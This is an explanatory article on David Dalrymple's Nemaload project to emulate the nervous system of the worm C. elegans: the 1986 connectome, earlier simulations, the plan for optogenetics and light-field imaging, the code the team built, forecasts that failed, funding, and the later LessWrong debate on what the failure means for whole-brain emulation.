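# Nemaload: David Dalrymple's abandoned attempt to emulate the nervous system of the worm C. elegans

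## The worm, its wiring diagram and the attempts to simulate it before 2011

Nemaload was David Dalrymple's attempt, between about 2011 and 2013, to copy the nervous system of a living roundworm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, into software. He gave up long before he had a working copy. People still bring the project up because the worm has only 302 neurons and a published wiring diagram, so failure on this animal looks like bad news for anyone hoping to do the same with a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, drew roughly that lesson. Asterisk's *We Can Must and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) still counted simulating the worm as an open problem.

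### The worm and its wiring diagram

*C. elegans* is a transparent worm, about a millimetre long, that lives on bacteria in damp soil and rotting plants. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, picked it in the 1960s after a long search for an animal with convenient genetics, some behaviour worth explaining, and a nervous system small enough to map every synapse (the contact where one neuron passes a signal to another). *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts that the fruit fly, with around 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex. Most of the worms are hermaphrodites, which fertilise their own eggs. Every hermaphrodite has exactly 302 neurons, while males have 383. The worm follows chemical traces to food, seeks out particular temperatures, backs away from a touch on the head and, according to the primer *A Transparent Window into Biology*, learns by association.

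Brenner's group published the wiring diagram in 1986 in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986). They cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices under an electron microscope and followed each neuron from one photograph to the next through some 8,000 prints. They had hoped to trace the neurons by computer, but their room-sized machine had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so John White and Eileen Southgate, a technician, did most of the tracing by hand with coloured drafting pens. The work took fifteen years. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a transmitter onto another; 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly between cells; and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles.

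Emmons reports that biologists found a single mistake in the tracing when they later made the neurons glow in live worms and compared them with the drawings. The record of contacts between neurons was less complete. Varshney and colleagues added and revised many contacts for *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, and still considered the result incomplete. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* counts 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions in their version.

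### What the map leaves out

Biologists call such a map a connectome. How far it gets a modeller depends on what else the model needs. In the simplest kind, which the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman (2014), in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, used to explain the problem, neuron $i$ fires when

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j > \theta_i$$

Here $x_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the synaptic weight, the strength of $j$'s effect on $i$, which is positive if $j$ excites $i$ and negative if it inhibits it. The threshold $\theta_i$ is the amount of input that neuron $i$ needs before it responds. A connectome shows which weights can differ from zero but not their values, and it contains no thresholds. In the updated map, 279 neurons outside the worm's feeding organ have synapses, and 2,194 ordered pairs of them share at least one chemical synapse. So even this toy model needs more than two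 thousand weights and 279 thresholds from another source.

The micrographs do offer hints about strength, since two neurons that share many synapses probably affect each other more than two that share one. The sign is harder. Nobody can tell from the images whether a synapse excites or inhibits, as Emmons points out, so modellers go by chemistry instead. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018), in *c302*, treat synapses from neurons that release the transmitter GABA as inhibitory and all the others as excitatory, and describe this as a first approximation. (It can hardly be more than that, because the effect of a transmitter depends on the receptor at the receiving end.)

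In 1986, researchers could not fill this gap by recording from the cells with electrodes, because the worm was too small. White and colleagues had to reason by analogy from *Ascaris*, a parasitic relative about 10 centimetres long, whose motor neurons closely match those of *C. elegans* and are big enough to record from. Researchers later made electrode recordings in *C. elegans* itself, but Emmons still described this as difficult in 2015.

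The threshold model is also the wrong kind of model for this animal. Neurons in a mammal's brain mostly signal by spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses of voltage. Those pulses depend on voltage-gated sodium channels, which the worm lacks. The voltage of a typical worm neuron instead rises and falls gradually, and the amount of transmitter it releases changes with it. According to *Reduced Ca2+ transient amplitudes may signify increased or decreased depolarization*, biologists believe that the vast majority of communication between the worm's neurons uses such graded voltages. Researchers have found exceptions that do spike, first AWA, a sensory neuron, and then two motor neurons that control defecation, as *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials* describes.

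A graded synapse has no moment of firing, so a model of it has to describe a continuous flow. The open-source simulation project OpenWorm uses this form in its design document, OpenWorm's *DD001* (2026):

$$I = g\,s\,(V_{\text{post}} - E), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = k\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{V_{\text{pre}} - V_{\text{th}}}{\delta}\right)(1-s) - \frac{s}{\tau}$$

The current $I$ through the synapse depends on $s$, which measures how far the synapse is open, from 0 to 1. Because $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, $s$ rises smoothly as the sending cell's voltage $V_{\text{pre}}$ passes $V_{\text{th}}$. The constant $\delta$ sets how gradual the rise is, $k$ sets how fast it is, and $s$ then decays over a time $\tau$. The constant $g$ sets the strength of the connection, and $E$ determines whether it excites or inhibits. Any of these could differ from synapse to synapse in a real worm. OpenWorm lacks measurements,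 so it gives every chemical synapse the same $g$, 0.09 nanosiemens, and takes the electrical properties of its neurons from a model of a muscle cell.

Some signals never pass through a synapse. White and colleagues acknowledged that peptide transmitters can act at a considerable distance, that hormones can act even further away, and that current may leak between adjacent nerve fibres. A reconstruction from slices shows none of these signals. It also can't show how the nervous system changes over time, because the slices come from dead animals. Brenner would not have minded missing those changes. When a colleague proposed to study learning in the worm, he replied that he did not think worms learned or remembered anything.

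### A typical worm and a particular worm

Worms can learn, for instance, that a certain temperature means food, and this affects what counts as a successful simulation. They grow no new neurons or connections when they learn, so Kaufman concluded that they must be changing the weights of existing connections (a change in thresholds might also explain it). A generic model of a typical worm ignores this learning, while an upload would copy one particular worm, including what it has learned.

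Kaufman drew the distinction because the news site Science Alert had announced that researchers had uploaded a worm. The OpenWorm researchers had in fact run a model of the worm's wiring in a small robot, which then did a few wormlike things. As far as Kaufman could tell, they had set every connection to either +1 or −1. These values never changed, so the robot could not learn, and they did not come from an individual animal, so it was not a copy of any particular worm.

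Even with perfect weights, the 1986 map would not have yielded an upload, because it does not depict a single worm. White and colleagues pieced it together from several overlapping series of slices, and used a male for one stretch of the body where they had no hermaphrodite. This mostly did no harm, since the wiring varies little between worms, but in one animal a motor neuron lacked the branch that normally carries all its connections to muscle. White and colleagues suspected that accidents like this might cause non-genetic differences in behavior.

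Kaufman suggested a test for whether a worm had been uploaded. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in the opposite way. They would then scan worms from both groups, build a simulation from each scan, and check whether each simulation responds to the simulated stimulus as its own group does. A generic model would fail because it has a single set of weights and responds identically whichever group it is supposed to represent. To pass, the scans would have to capture whatever the training had altered. Passing would still be limited evidence, since a scan might capture the few altered connections and miss much else. Kaufman called it only "good progress" and also wanted to see the simulated worms learn. Dalrymple later named nearly the same demonstration as Nemaload's final goal.

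### Simulations of the 1990s and 2000s

By 2011 several groups had set out to simulate the whole animal, but nobody had come near that standard. The NemaSys project at the University of Oregon, in about 1997, planned to include the body, every neuron, every synapse and a complete set of senses. OpenWorm's history of the field lists four papers from the project on parts of the model, but no complete model. The Perfect C. elegans Project, with researchers from Sony, Keio University and the University of Maryland, published an initial report in 1998, when its simulation was still incomplete, and apparently nothing after that.

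A group at Hiroshima University got further with its Virtual C. elegans project of about 2004. Michiyo Suzuki, Toshio Tsuji and their colleagues simulated a worm that backed away when poked on the head. They did not know the connection weights, so they used a genetic algorithm to find some. The algorithm tries many sets of weights, scores each by how wormlike the resulting behaviour is, and generates the next round from the best. Kaufman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), called this step "kind of cheating".

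He had a point. The program selects weights that produce a retreat, and there may be a great many such sets, few of them like the worm's own. *The digital sphinx*, by Brunton, Abe and colleagues, has since shown that plausible movement is weak evidence for a model. They trained an artificial network to make a simulated fly walk, using the activity of a simulated network based on the worm's connectome. The fly walked, but this was not a discovery about worms or flies.

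Other groups worked on simulating the worm's body. Earlier simulations had assumed equal friction at all points along the worm, which would have prevented it from crawling normally. Jordan Boyle and Netta Cohen at Leeds (2009) and Roger Mailler at Tulsa (2010) published better mechanical models. In Russia, Andrey Palyanov had been building CyberElegans, a simulation of the worm's muscles and neural network, since 2007. A good body model is necessary for checking whether a simulated nervous system does anything sensible, but it does not supply the missing weights.

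### Kaufman's estimate

Kaufman had looked into these projects hoping to find one that worked. He posted the results on LessWrong in October 2011 as *Whole Brain Emulation*, the term for software that reproduces a complete nervous system closely enough to behave as the original does. The connectome had been available for 25 years, and computers had long been able to handle 302 neurons, so he thought somebody should have emulated the worm by then. Instead, he found a series of groups that had tried for a while and moved on. He concluded that emulating a human brain was "probably hundreds of years" away.

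Pressed in the comments, he showed his arithmetic. The worm had taken 25 years so far and might take another ten. A human would need perhaps 100 times as much discovery and innovation, but early successes would attract more people, which might speed things up tenfold:

$$\frac{100}{10} \times (25 + 10) = 350 \text{ years}$$

The argument depends almost entirely on the factor of 100, which other commenters disputed. One cited the Human Genome Project, where most of the work went into developing methods and the rest followed quickly. Another suspected that the real obstacle was the complexity of individual cells, not their number. If so, whoever first emulates a worm will already be most of the way to emulating larger brains, and a long wait for the worm does not imply a long wait afterwards. Kaufman replied that methods that work on worms may well not carry over to people, because worms are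 transparent and thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell at once, have limited inputs and outputs and fixed wiring, and learn poorly. He granted that this was not strong evidence.

In the blog version of 2 November 2011, he counted from the first simulation projects instead of from the wiring diagram, which cut the 25 years to 15 and the total to 250. He also stated his conclusion more cautiously, saying that there were huge uncertainties but that he did not think anyone would be uploaded in this century. Commenters had told him about two projects then under way, OpenWorm and Dalrymple's. He said these had not changed his view of how hard the problem was, though he expected to learn from their results. He guessed that a simulated worm would arrive in about ten years.

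### OpenWorm

OpenWorm grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain, which Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, posted on Twitter on 1 January 2010. He addressed it to the Whole Brain Catalog, a project that Stephen Larson, then a doctoral student in San Diego, worked for. A year later Idili, Larson and Matteo Cantarelli agreed to start an open-source project, and within weeks Palyanov joined them, bringing CyberElegans. By autumn 2011 they had published a structural model of all 302 neurons in NeuroML, a standard computer format for describing nerve cells. They planned to add the connectome and whatever was known about the cells' biophysics, then connect the model to a simulated soft body, whose movements would show whether the neurons were behaving appropriately.

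Researchers disagreed about whether to attempt a simulation yet. Kaufman had written to Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who worked on brain scanning. Hayworth passed on the opinion of David Hall, who helped maintain the worm's anatomical data, that so little was known about how the neurons and synapses function that nobody should spend time simulating the worm from existing datasets. Hayworth thought a well-studied piece of mammalian nervous tissue, such as the retina, might be easier. Larson disagreed, arguing that the retina had no connectome yet, that biologists still disputed its cell types, and that recording from it was far more expensive than recording from a worm. He called the signs of the synapses "known unknowns", to which a simulation could assign provisional values until someone measured the real ones. He also argued that building the framework first would show experimenters which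 measurements to make.

That is a fair defence of building a framework, though it involves conceding Hall's point about the data. OpenWorm started from the anatomy, mostly of dead worms, and left the missing numbers for later. Dalrymple, who replied in the same LessWrong thread, thought the connectome was not very helpful for emulation and planned to get the numbers from living animals first.

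## What Nemaload planned and what it built, 2011 to 2014

Dalrymple was a computer scientist before he worked on the worm. He began graduate work at the MIT Media Lab in 2006, aged 14, took a master's degree there two years later with a thesis on computers that run without a central clock, and then started a doctorate under Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. According to 33rd Square's *David Dalrymple On Project NEMALOAD* (2013), a summer course at Singularity University in California turned him towards neuroscience in 2010, and in 2011 he moved to Harvard's doctoral programme in biophysics on the advice of the faculty. That November he went back to Minsky's class to explain the move, partly because Minsky professed disdain for everything in neuroscience. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *David Dalrymple*, his talk was called "Mind vs. Brain: Confessions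 of a Defector".

Early in 2012 Dalrymple was still doing coursework and laboratory training at Harvard, and planned to write his thesis on the worm. Later that year he took leave and signed a research grant agreement with the Thiel Foundation, the investor Peter Thiel's charity, so that he could work independently. But people often call Nemaload an MIT project. He kept an affiliation with the MIT Media Lab, and MIT's Synthetic Neurobiology group listed him on its website in 2011.

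Asterisk dates the end of the project to 2012, and the 2021 post *Whole Brain Emulation* has Dalrymple leaving it that year. This looks too early. 33rd Square described the work as current in February 2013, and Nemaload's programmers were updating their code throughout that autumn. By May 2014 Dalrymple was an engineer at Twitter. (His LessWrong profile, under the name davidad, lists later posts at Protocol Labs, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where he became a programme director for AI safety.)

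Nemaload had publicity goals as well as scientific ones. Dalrymple wanted mainstream thinkers to take uploading seriously and to start discussing the ethics of human uploads before any existed. He also hoped to challenge the prevailing approaches in neuroscience and to teach interested amateurs the mathematics, physics and biology involved.

### The argument for working on living worms

Dalrymple, writing as davidad, gave his reasons in October 2011 in the LessWrong thread under Kaufman's post. He compared the worm's connectome to a circuit diagram with all the symbols for resistors, capacitors and transistors erased, leaving only the connecting lines. He doubted that anyone could work out from those lines what the circuit did.

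The comparison is a little harsh, since modellers can guess a few of the symbols, such as a synapse's sign from its transmitter, but most are missing.

Another commenter took this to mean that even a complete scan of a human brain, at a resolution of 5 nanometres, could not capture the individual. Dalrymple replied that such a scan would hold much more than a connectome, especially if the tissue had been stained with the right chemicals, and that researchers might one day find that a neuron's shape or staining predicts its properties well. But nobody yet knew which properties mattered, he said, "even in C. elegans, let alone mammalian cortex". So part of his case for studying living worms was that experimenters would have to find out what the neurons do before anyone could say what to look for in dead tissue.

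Dalrymple proposed to perturb individual neurons thousands of times, record how the rest of the network responded, and use a statistical model to choose each new perturbation based on the results so far.

### Why watching is not enough

A small invented circuit shows what the perturbations are for. It has three neurons, and time moves in steps. Neuron C drives neuron A with a weight of 1 and a delay of one step. Neuron B receives $w$ times A's last value, plus $v$ times the value C had one step before that:

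$$A_t = C_{t-1}, \qquad B_t = w\,A_{t-1} + v\,C_{t-2}$$

Since $A_{t-1}$ always equals $C_{t-2}$, the second equation reduces to

$$B_t = (w + v)\,C_{t-2}$$

Suppose an experimenter records all three neurons for a week without disturbing them and finds that B is always 0.8 times what C was two steps earlier. Then $w + v = 0.8$, but more recording of this kind won't determine $w$ and $v$ separately. C might affect B only through A ($w = 0.8$, $v = 0$), or A might have no effect on B ($w = 0$, $v = 0.8$). C might also excite B through A while inhibiting it directly ($w = 1.5$, $v = -0.7$). All three possibilities fit the recordings, but they predict different behavior if A dies or if learning changes the connection from A to B.

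Now the experimenter raises A alone by one unit. One step later, B rises by $w$. If B rises by 0.3, the experimenter knows that $w = 0.3$ and $v = 0.5$.

The choice of neuron matters, which is why Dalrymple wanted a model to choose the experiments. One extra unit in C, for example, would have raised B by 0.8 two steps later, which the experimenter could already have predicted from the recordings.

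In a real worm, neuron A would not copy C exactly, and if A also fluctuated on its own, a long enough recording could in principle separate $w$ from $v$. But a fourth neuron, outside the microscope's view, might be driving both A and B, and then A would seem to affect B when it did not. Stimulation also deals with this problem, because the experimenter decides when A becomes active, rather than the rest of the worm's nervous system.

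### The planned loop

The loop starts with genetically modifying the worm so that each neuron makes two extra proteins. One glows more brightly as calcium rises in an active cell (calcium imaging), and the other lets light switch the cell on or off (optogenetics). The proteins have to respond to different colours, or the light used for imaging will also stimulate the neurons. The worm is well suited to this part of the plan because it takes up new genes easily and its transparent body lets light in and out.

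Dalrymple also listed features of the worm that make imaging harder. One was that its rounded body acts as a cylindrical lens, bending light and distorting the view of whatever is inside. Another was "being three-dimensional at all". An ordinary microscope focuses on one plane at a time, so it has to step through a stack of planes to cover the worm's depth, and the neurons' activity may change before it reaches the last one.

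Light-field microscopy avoids the stepping. The microscope has a grid of tiny lenses in front of its camera, with a patch of pixels behind each lens. The lens that light passes through shows its position in the image, and the pixel it lands on behind that lens shows the direction it came from. Light from different depths spreads across the lenses in different patterns, so a computer can reconstruct a three-dimensional picture from a single exposure. The picture is less sharp, because position and direction have to share the same pixels. With a camera of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels and 20 by 20 pixels behind each lens, the microscope would record 400 directions but only 100 by 100 positions. An abstract for the 2015 International Worm Meeting, in the database WormBase, still called light-field microscopy a new technique.

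The best evidence that the plan for stimulation might work came from Harvard. In January 2011 Andrew Leifer, a graduate student in biophysics there, and his colleagues published a system that could aim laser light at chosen cells in a worm while it swam freely. Scientific American's *Single Worm Neurons Remotely Controlled with Lasers* describes a motorised stage that kept the worm under the microscope, and software that found the target cells in each video frame and aimed the laser at them. It did this about 50 times a second, to within 30 microns (0.03 millimetres). The group made worms stop, lay eggs, and back away as if they had been touched. By blocking stretches of nerve and muscle, the group also showed that the swimming signal travels down the body partly through the muscle cells. A second team published a similar system in the same issue of the journal.

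Leifer, too, hoped for "a computational model of the entire nervous system" and compared it to uploading a rudimentary mind. But the Harvard system fell short of what Nemaload needed. Its 30-micron spot of light was several times as wide as a worm neuron's cell body, and neurons in the head sit close together. The group could single out cells because they had put the light-sensitive protein into only a few types of neuron. In Dalrymple's plan every neuron would carry the protein, so the beam alone would have to select the cell. The Harvard experiments also measured mainly the worm's behavior, not how the rest of its neurons responded.

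Dalrymple's answer to the first problem was two-photon stimulation, as he recalled in a comment under *Whole Brain Emulation*. An ordinary beam activates the protein all along its path, including in cells above and below the target. A two-photon laser uses infrared light. Each infrared photon carries only about half the energy required, so a molecule responds only if it absorbs two at almost the same time. The chance of this rises with the square of the brightness, so where the beam is a tenth as bright as at its focus, it has about a hundredth of the effect. This lets the experimenter activate one cell without its neighbours.

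The recording yields flickering spots, and researchers then have to work out which neuron each spot represents. The worm's bending makes this difficult. A natural first step is to trace the worm's central axis and measure each cell's position along it, so that the coordinates bend with the body. Dalrymple also complained of the nervous system's "minimal symmetry", presumably because it means researchers can't measure one part and assume that the others are copies.

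Identifying the cells also lets researchers combine results from different animals. The worm's 302 neurons form 90,902 ordered pairs. If the microscope records every neuron at once, stimulating each in turn covers all the pairs in 302 trials. Running each trial ten times to average out the noise brings the total to about 3,000. Even at half a minute per trial, this would take 25 hours, so researchers would probably need to divide the work among several worms. Dalrymple saw an advantage in the worms being "essentially clonal", because one could stand in for another. That is true for most purposes, but combined data give a generic model. To upload one trained worm, researchers would still have to measure what the training had changed in that worm.

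In the last part of the loop, which engineers call system identification, a program uses statistics to estimate the equations that connect the stimuli to the responses. This meant solving for $w$ and $v$ in the three-neuron circuit, but in the worm it would mean estimating thousands of values from noisy images, when nobody was sure what form the neurons' equations took. The program would then choose the next stimulus and repeat the cycle, though Dalrymple did not specify in his comment how it should choose. A common rule is to run the experiment for which the predictions of the models that still fit the data differ most, which in the example means stimulating A and leaving C alone.

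Dalrymple did not expect computing power to be an obstacle. He thought the finished simulation should run in real time on a laptop, perhaps on an iPhone, or at worst on a few servers. He also thought the virtual world's graphics and physics would take more than five times as much computation as the worm's mind.

### What the team built

Nemaload's page on the code-sharing site GitHub holds 14 repositories and describes the project as an effort to build "electro-optical neural interrogation tools". The table lists the main repositories alongside the steps of the plan.

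| Step | Public code | Last update |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | *LFDisplay*, an interface for a light-field microscope | not shown |
| Viewing the images | *nemashow*, a viewer that runs in a web browser | November 2013 |
| Finding the worm's posture | *pose_extraction*, which fits a curve to its body in three dimensions | April 2014 |
| Extracting neural activity | *sigextract*, a set of signal-extraction tools | November 2013 |
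| Fitting a model | *toy_system*, a few simulated neurons to practise on | August 2013 |
| Theory of the experiments | *theory*, on what mathematical objects to look for and how to learn about them | October 2013 |
| Stimulating neurons | no sign of any | |

Most of this software is for getting images and making them usable. Nemaload's workflow tools include a program that finds the size, spacing and position of the tiny lenses in a light-field picture. A computer needs these numbers to tell which pixels belong to which lens and so recover the directions of the light. Another tool marks points along the worm's "virtual backbone". The programmers started a faster version of the lens-finding program but left it unfinished when other tasks took priority.

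In late 2013 the Nemaload team had images of real worms, but apparently no reliable recordings of what individual neurons were doing. *NEMASHOW*, the guide to the project's image viewer, gives the size of the raw dataset as about 30 gigabytes. If the camera produced uncompressed four-megapixel images at two bytes per pixel, that is about 3,750 images, or only 75 seconds of video at 50 frames a second. The dataset included light-field images and some experimental ones from light-sheet microscopy, in which a thin sheet of laser light illuminates one slice of the worm at a time. According to the guide, users should treat the neuron positions in the viewer as "just a demo", and signal extraction was still in progress.

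One modelling repository, *toy_system*, uses Izhikevich neurons, a standard simplified model of cells that fire spikes. Most worm neurons do not spike, but this hardly matters for a practice problem meant to test whether a method can recover equations the programmer already knows. Two more repositories are copies of OpenWorm's, one with its NeuroML model of the worm and one with a program that converts drawings of neurons into NeuroML. Dalrymple also contributed to a 2013 survey of neural recording methods, which dealt mainly with what various techniques could achieve in theory and drew mostly on other people's work.

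Nemaload published no emulation, and there is no sign that the team connected stimulation, recording and model fitting into a working loop, even for a handful of neurons. A commenter on the post *Whole Brain Emulation* asked whether Dalrymple had ever built his automated device for collecting data from living cells. The post's author looked into it and replied that Dalrymple had not.

### The forecasts

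In October 2011 Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Suprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Gwern, a writer who collected such forecasts, asked him for one specific enough to record on PredictionBook, a website where people log predictions and later mark them right or wrong. Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that one would exist by 1 January 2020.

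Gwern also asked how anyone would judge whether a simulation was "complete" or "functional". Dalrymple replied that the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, takes months to turn even a fairly clear goal into objective rules. He did not think this was worth doing for his own project, since he could ask himself whether the result felt satisfying. That test may be enough for a researcher deciding when to stop, but a forecast that depends on it is a poor one because nobody else can check it.

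Other commenters questioned the 99.8%. One pointed out that a 0.2% chance of some civilisation-disrupting event in eight years is roughly a 2% chance per century, which did not seem unreasonable. That risk alone would use up Dalrymple's entire margin, leaving no room for more mundane causes of delay. Dalrymple replied that he gave 0.04% to anything that might disrupt neuroscience, including the collapse of civilisation, which works out to about 0.5% per century. He gave the other 0.16% to the worm being so hard that it would take eight years, and left nothing for the possibility that he would stop and nobody would carry on.

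The two forecasts are also odd when taken together. Dalrymple allowed a 24% chance of missing the 2014 date, but only 0.2% of missing both. If he did miss the first, his numbers implied that success by 2020 was still

$$\frac{0.998 - 0.76}{1 - 0.76} \approx 99.2\%$$

likely. In other words, failing to finish on time should barely have shaken his confidence, although a missed deadline is usually good evidence that a problem is harder than it looked.

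Dalrymple accepted that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take, but said that knowing about it did not make it go away. The objector suggested subtracting 10 to 15 percentage points from any technological prediction. Another commenter offered to bet against the 99.8%. A third, citing the "wild unwarranted optimism" of new doctoral students, predicted that Dalrymple would graduate in five or six years with a result nowhere near his original goal, and gave a 90% chance that there would be no emulation by 2015.

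That commenter was right about the emulation. No complete simulation existed in June 2014 or in January 2020. Dalrymple's forecasts were recorded on PredictionBook, although *Whole Brain Emulation* states that they never were. Gwern linked to both entries in the original thread, and a later reply there reports that both were judged wrong.

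## Why the project stopped and what people conclude from it

Dalrymple most likely stopped in late 2013. The project's GitHub page, Nemaload, gives its dates as "circa 2011–2013", and in 2021 Dalrymple counted the years of neglect from 2014. Some accounts say he left the project in 2012, but they may have confused this with his leave from Harvard. In April of that year he was still introducing the project to LessWrong readers in *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (davidad, 2012). One piece of code was last updated in April 2014, but by that December a commenter under *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* described Nemaload as stalled.

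### Money and difficulty

Dalrymple explained why he stopped in October 2021, in the comments under *Whole Brain Emulation*. He had received on the order of $10,000 from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and then on the order of $100,000 from Thiel. Finishing would have cost about $1 million, and he had raised only about a tenth of that when Thiel lost interest. A reader asked why, apparently without getting an answer, and neither funder seems to have given a public account.

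He had made a similar point earlier on the question site Quora, where he wrote that with $1 million he "wouldn't have had to cancel the project when I did". The money would probably have kept the project going longer, but that doesn't show it would have worked. The $1 million is also his own estimate, and his estimates for this project tended to be optimistic.

Petr Baudiš, a member of the team, listed the difficulties in *Mind Uploading in C. Elegans*, an undated set of slides he wrote while the project was still running. He wrote that fast, sharp three-dimensional microscopy was difficult and expensive, and that the team was very small. More money would have helped with both. But he also wrote that modelling was still very imprecise and that the team had no clue how to account for hormones, and it is less obvious that another $900,000 would have fixed those problems.

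Asterisk attributes the failure to timing, because in 2013 the tools for seeing what happens inside neurons either did not exist or were not ready for practical use. Dalrymple partly agrees. He wrote in 2021 that he had certainly been overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be, especially with the microscopy and machine learning of 2012.

He also listed the fields in which the project had to advance the state of the art. There were at least six: genetic engineering of the worm, electro-optical engineering, computer vision, quantitative neuroanatomy, mathematical modelling and automated experimental design. An upload needs every component, working to full specification. Suppose that each of the six had an 80% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others. The chance of having all six would be

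$$0.8^6 \approx 26\%$$

To justify Dalrymple's 76% estimate for June 2014, each would have needed a chance of $0.76^{1/6}$, or about 95.5%, which is very high for research that nobody has done before.

### Why nobody took over

Dalrymple thought he had been even more overconfident about something else, namely that other people would continue the work. By his account very little happened from 2014 through 2017. Once or twice, an undergraduate on a summer internship in Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT looked into it for a month, and he guessed that this made up 3–8% of the effort worldwide. If one or two months of an intern's time really was 3–8% of the total, then the whole world put in somewhere between one and five and a half years of one person's work over those four years. (These are his impressions, so the range is only a rough guide.)

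His explanation concerns academic careers. He argued that a project is worth a researcher's full-time effort if it requires a breakthrough in only one narrow specialty, is very likely to produce an interesting scientific result or at least a method that other scientists want, and could plausibly lead towards treating a major disease. An ambitious postdoc in a famous laboratory might take on a project that meets one or two of these conditions, but Nemaload met none, and a responsible adviser would have steered a young scientist away from it.

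The project needed breakthroughs in at least six specialties. Even if everything worked, its scientific value was doubtful. Dalrymple thought the planned final step, uploading worms with different training, would mainly show that neural dynamics somehow encode learned behaviour, which most scientists already accept and sceptics would be extremely hard to convince of. Studying the upload might reveal a lot about how natural minds are designed, or the upload might just be a black box.

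Partial results would have been worth even less. Dalrymple imagined a team that had recorded half the neurons and could tell from the data whether the worm was searching for food, which anyone could tell by looking at the worm. The equipment would not have made a good methods paper either, because a biologist studying one circuit can engineer just those few neurons to glow and hold the worm still in a tiny channel, which is cheaper and works better. Holding the worm still disturbs its overall state, but that is a serious problem only for someone who wants to capture all of its behaviour.

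*C. elegans* is not the preferred animal for studying any human neurological disorder, and optical methods that work on a transparent worm will not work through a skull. Dalrymple compared the project to landing on the Moon as practice for a trip to Alpha Centauri. He conceded that a critic might say it was more like climbing a tree to get to the Moon, and that this objection was hard to answer.

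This account may well explain why no professor adopted the project, but it doesn't explain why Dalrymple dropped it. He had already left the usual academic path to work with Thiel's funding, which then ran out. The account is also one participant's recollection, and that participant pointed out that he had not been involved with Boyden's laboratory in those years and that it was hard to tell causes from side effects.

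There seems to be no account from the laboratory either, though Boyden has since argued publicly for work of this kind. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), he and Körding call for applying new tools to entire brains, starting with *C. elegans*. Dalrymple wrote in 2021 that, since about 2018, such work had no longer needed so many simultaneous breakthroughs, and that one of Boyden's doctoral students had been working explicitly in Nemaload's direction since 2020.

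### The 2021 post

Most people who know about Nemaload today probably learned of it from *Whole Brain Emulation*, the first LessWrong post by a user called niconiconi, published on 1 October 2021. Niconiconi had read about worm simulation on Wikipedia ten years earlier, remembered it in 2020, and wanted to know why nothing seemed to have come of it.

In the original version, niconiconi wrote that neither OpenWorm nor Nemaload appeared to have made significant progress. They quoted Larson, who told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way to where it needed to be. They also repeated Kaufman's 2011 estimate for human emulation, and ended by asking what had gone wrong and what the "unsolvable difficulties" were.

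They then added three updates. In the first, they gave Kaufman's 2014 explanation about the missing weights and thresholds and Dalrymple's Quora remark about money. They concluded that the recording technology was undeveloped and that "the funding simply isn't there".

The second update was about a 2020 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. An attendee had written about a talk by someone who had tried and failed to simulate the worm. The attendee did not name the speaker, but niconiconi took it to be Dalrymple. As the attendee remembered it, the speaker blamed technical constraints and believed that the technology to overcome them could now be built, but that nobody was interested in it. In this account, technical problems matter more than in the Quora remark, though it is a secondhand memory of a talk.

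In the third update, niconiconi directed readers to comments by Dalrymple and other insiders, who had responded within a week. niconiconi now described the field as understudied and underfunded but improving, and kept "No Progress" in the title although the updated post no longer really supported it. A commenter had pointed to a small project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, apparently by summer interns, in which a simulated worm reversed when it bumped into a wall. Each connection's weight was proportional to the number of synapses between the two neurons, which is crude, and the commenter called the project very small progress rather than none.

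The post *Whole Brain Emulation* received more than 220 points and 87 comments. LessWrong's editors selected it for their "Curated" list, and some local groups read it for their meetups. It later won a prize in the site's review of 2021. One reviewer liked it as a case study of how technologically optimistic projects turn out, and praised niconiconi for changing their mind in public. Another thought it was inadequate as an exercise in modelling the world.

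niconiconi did not disagree with the criticism, but said that they had never meant it as a forecasting exercise. They had wanted to review the research and ask for information. They admitted missing Kaufman's 2014 post and the account of the workshop, both of which were on LessWrong, and said they would have researched more patiently had they known how many people would read the result.

### From a worm to a human brain

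Kaufman had treated slow progress on worms as a reason to expect human emulation to take a very long time. By *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* he was gloomier still, writing that the prospects had become "substantially worse" because computers were no longer improving as quickly. (This matters for human brains but hardly for a worm's.)

Cogburn goes further in *The Simulation That Failed*, calling the worm the best argument against uploading and saying it is almost certainly impossible to recreate human intelligence. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth objected to similar reasoning by a worm researcher who had written that a map of connections is not sufficient to simulate a nervous system. He said the researcher was treating their own lack of success so far as proof that it could not be done.

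A commenter under the 2021 post made the objection with an analogy to rockets. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, so engineers might have thought that a rocket could soon land on its tail. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised in 1970 to do this by 1980 and failed, the commenter argued, that would not have justified concluding that it would take centuries. The commenter said SpaceX managed it in 2015. Another reader replied that the DC-X, an experimental rocket, had landed this way in 1993 on a budget of $60 million. If anything, the correction helps the argument, since it suggests that a budget of that size was enough two decades earlier.

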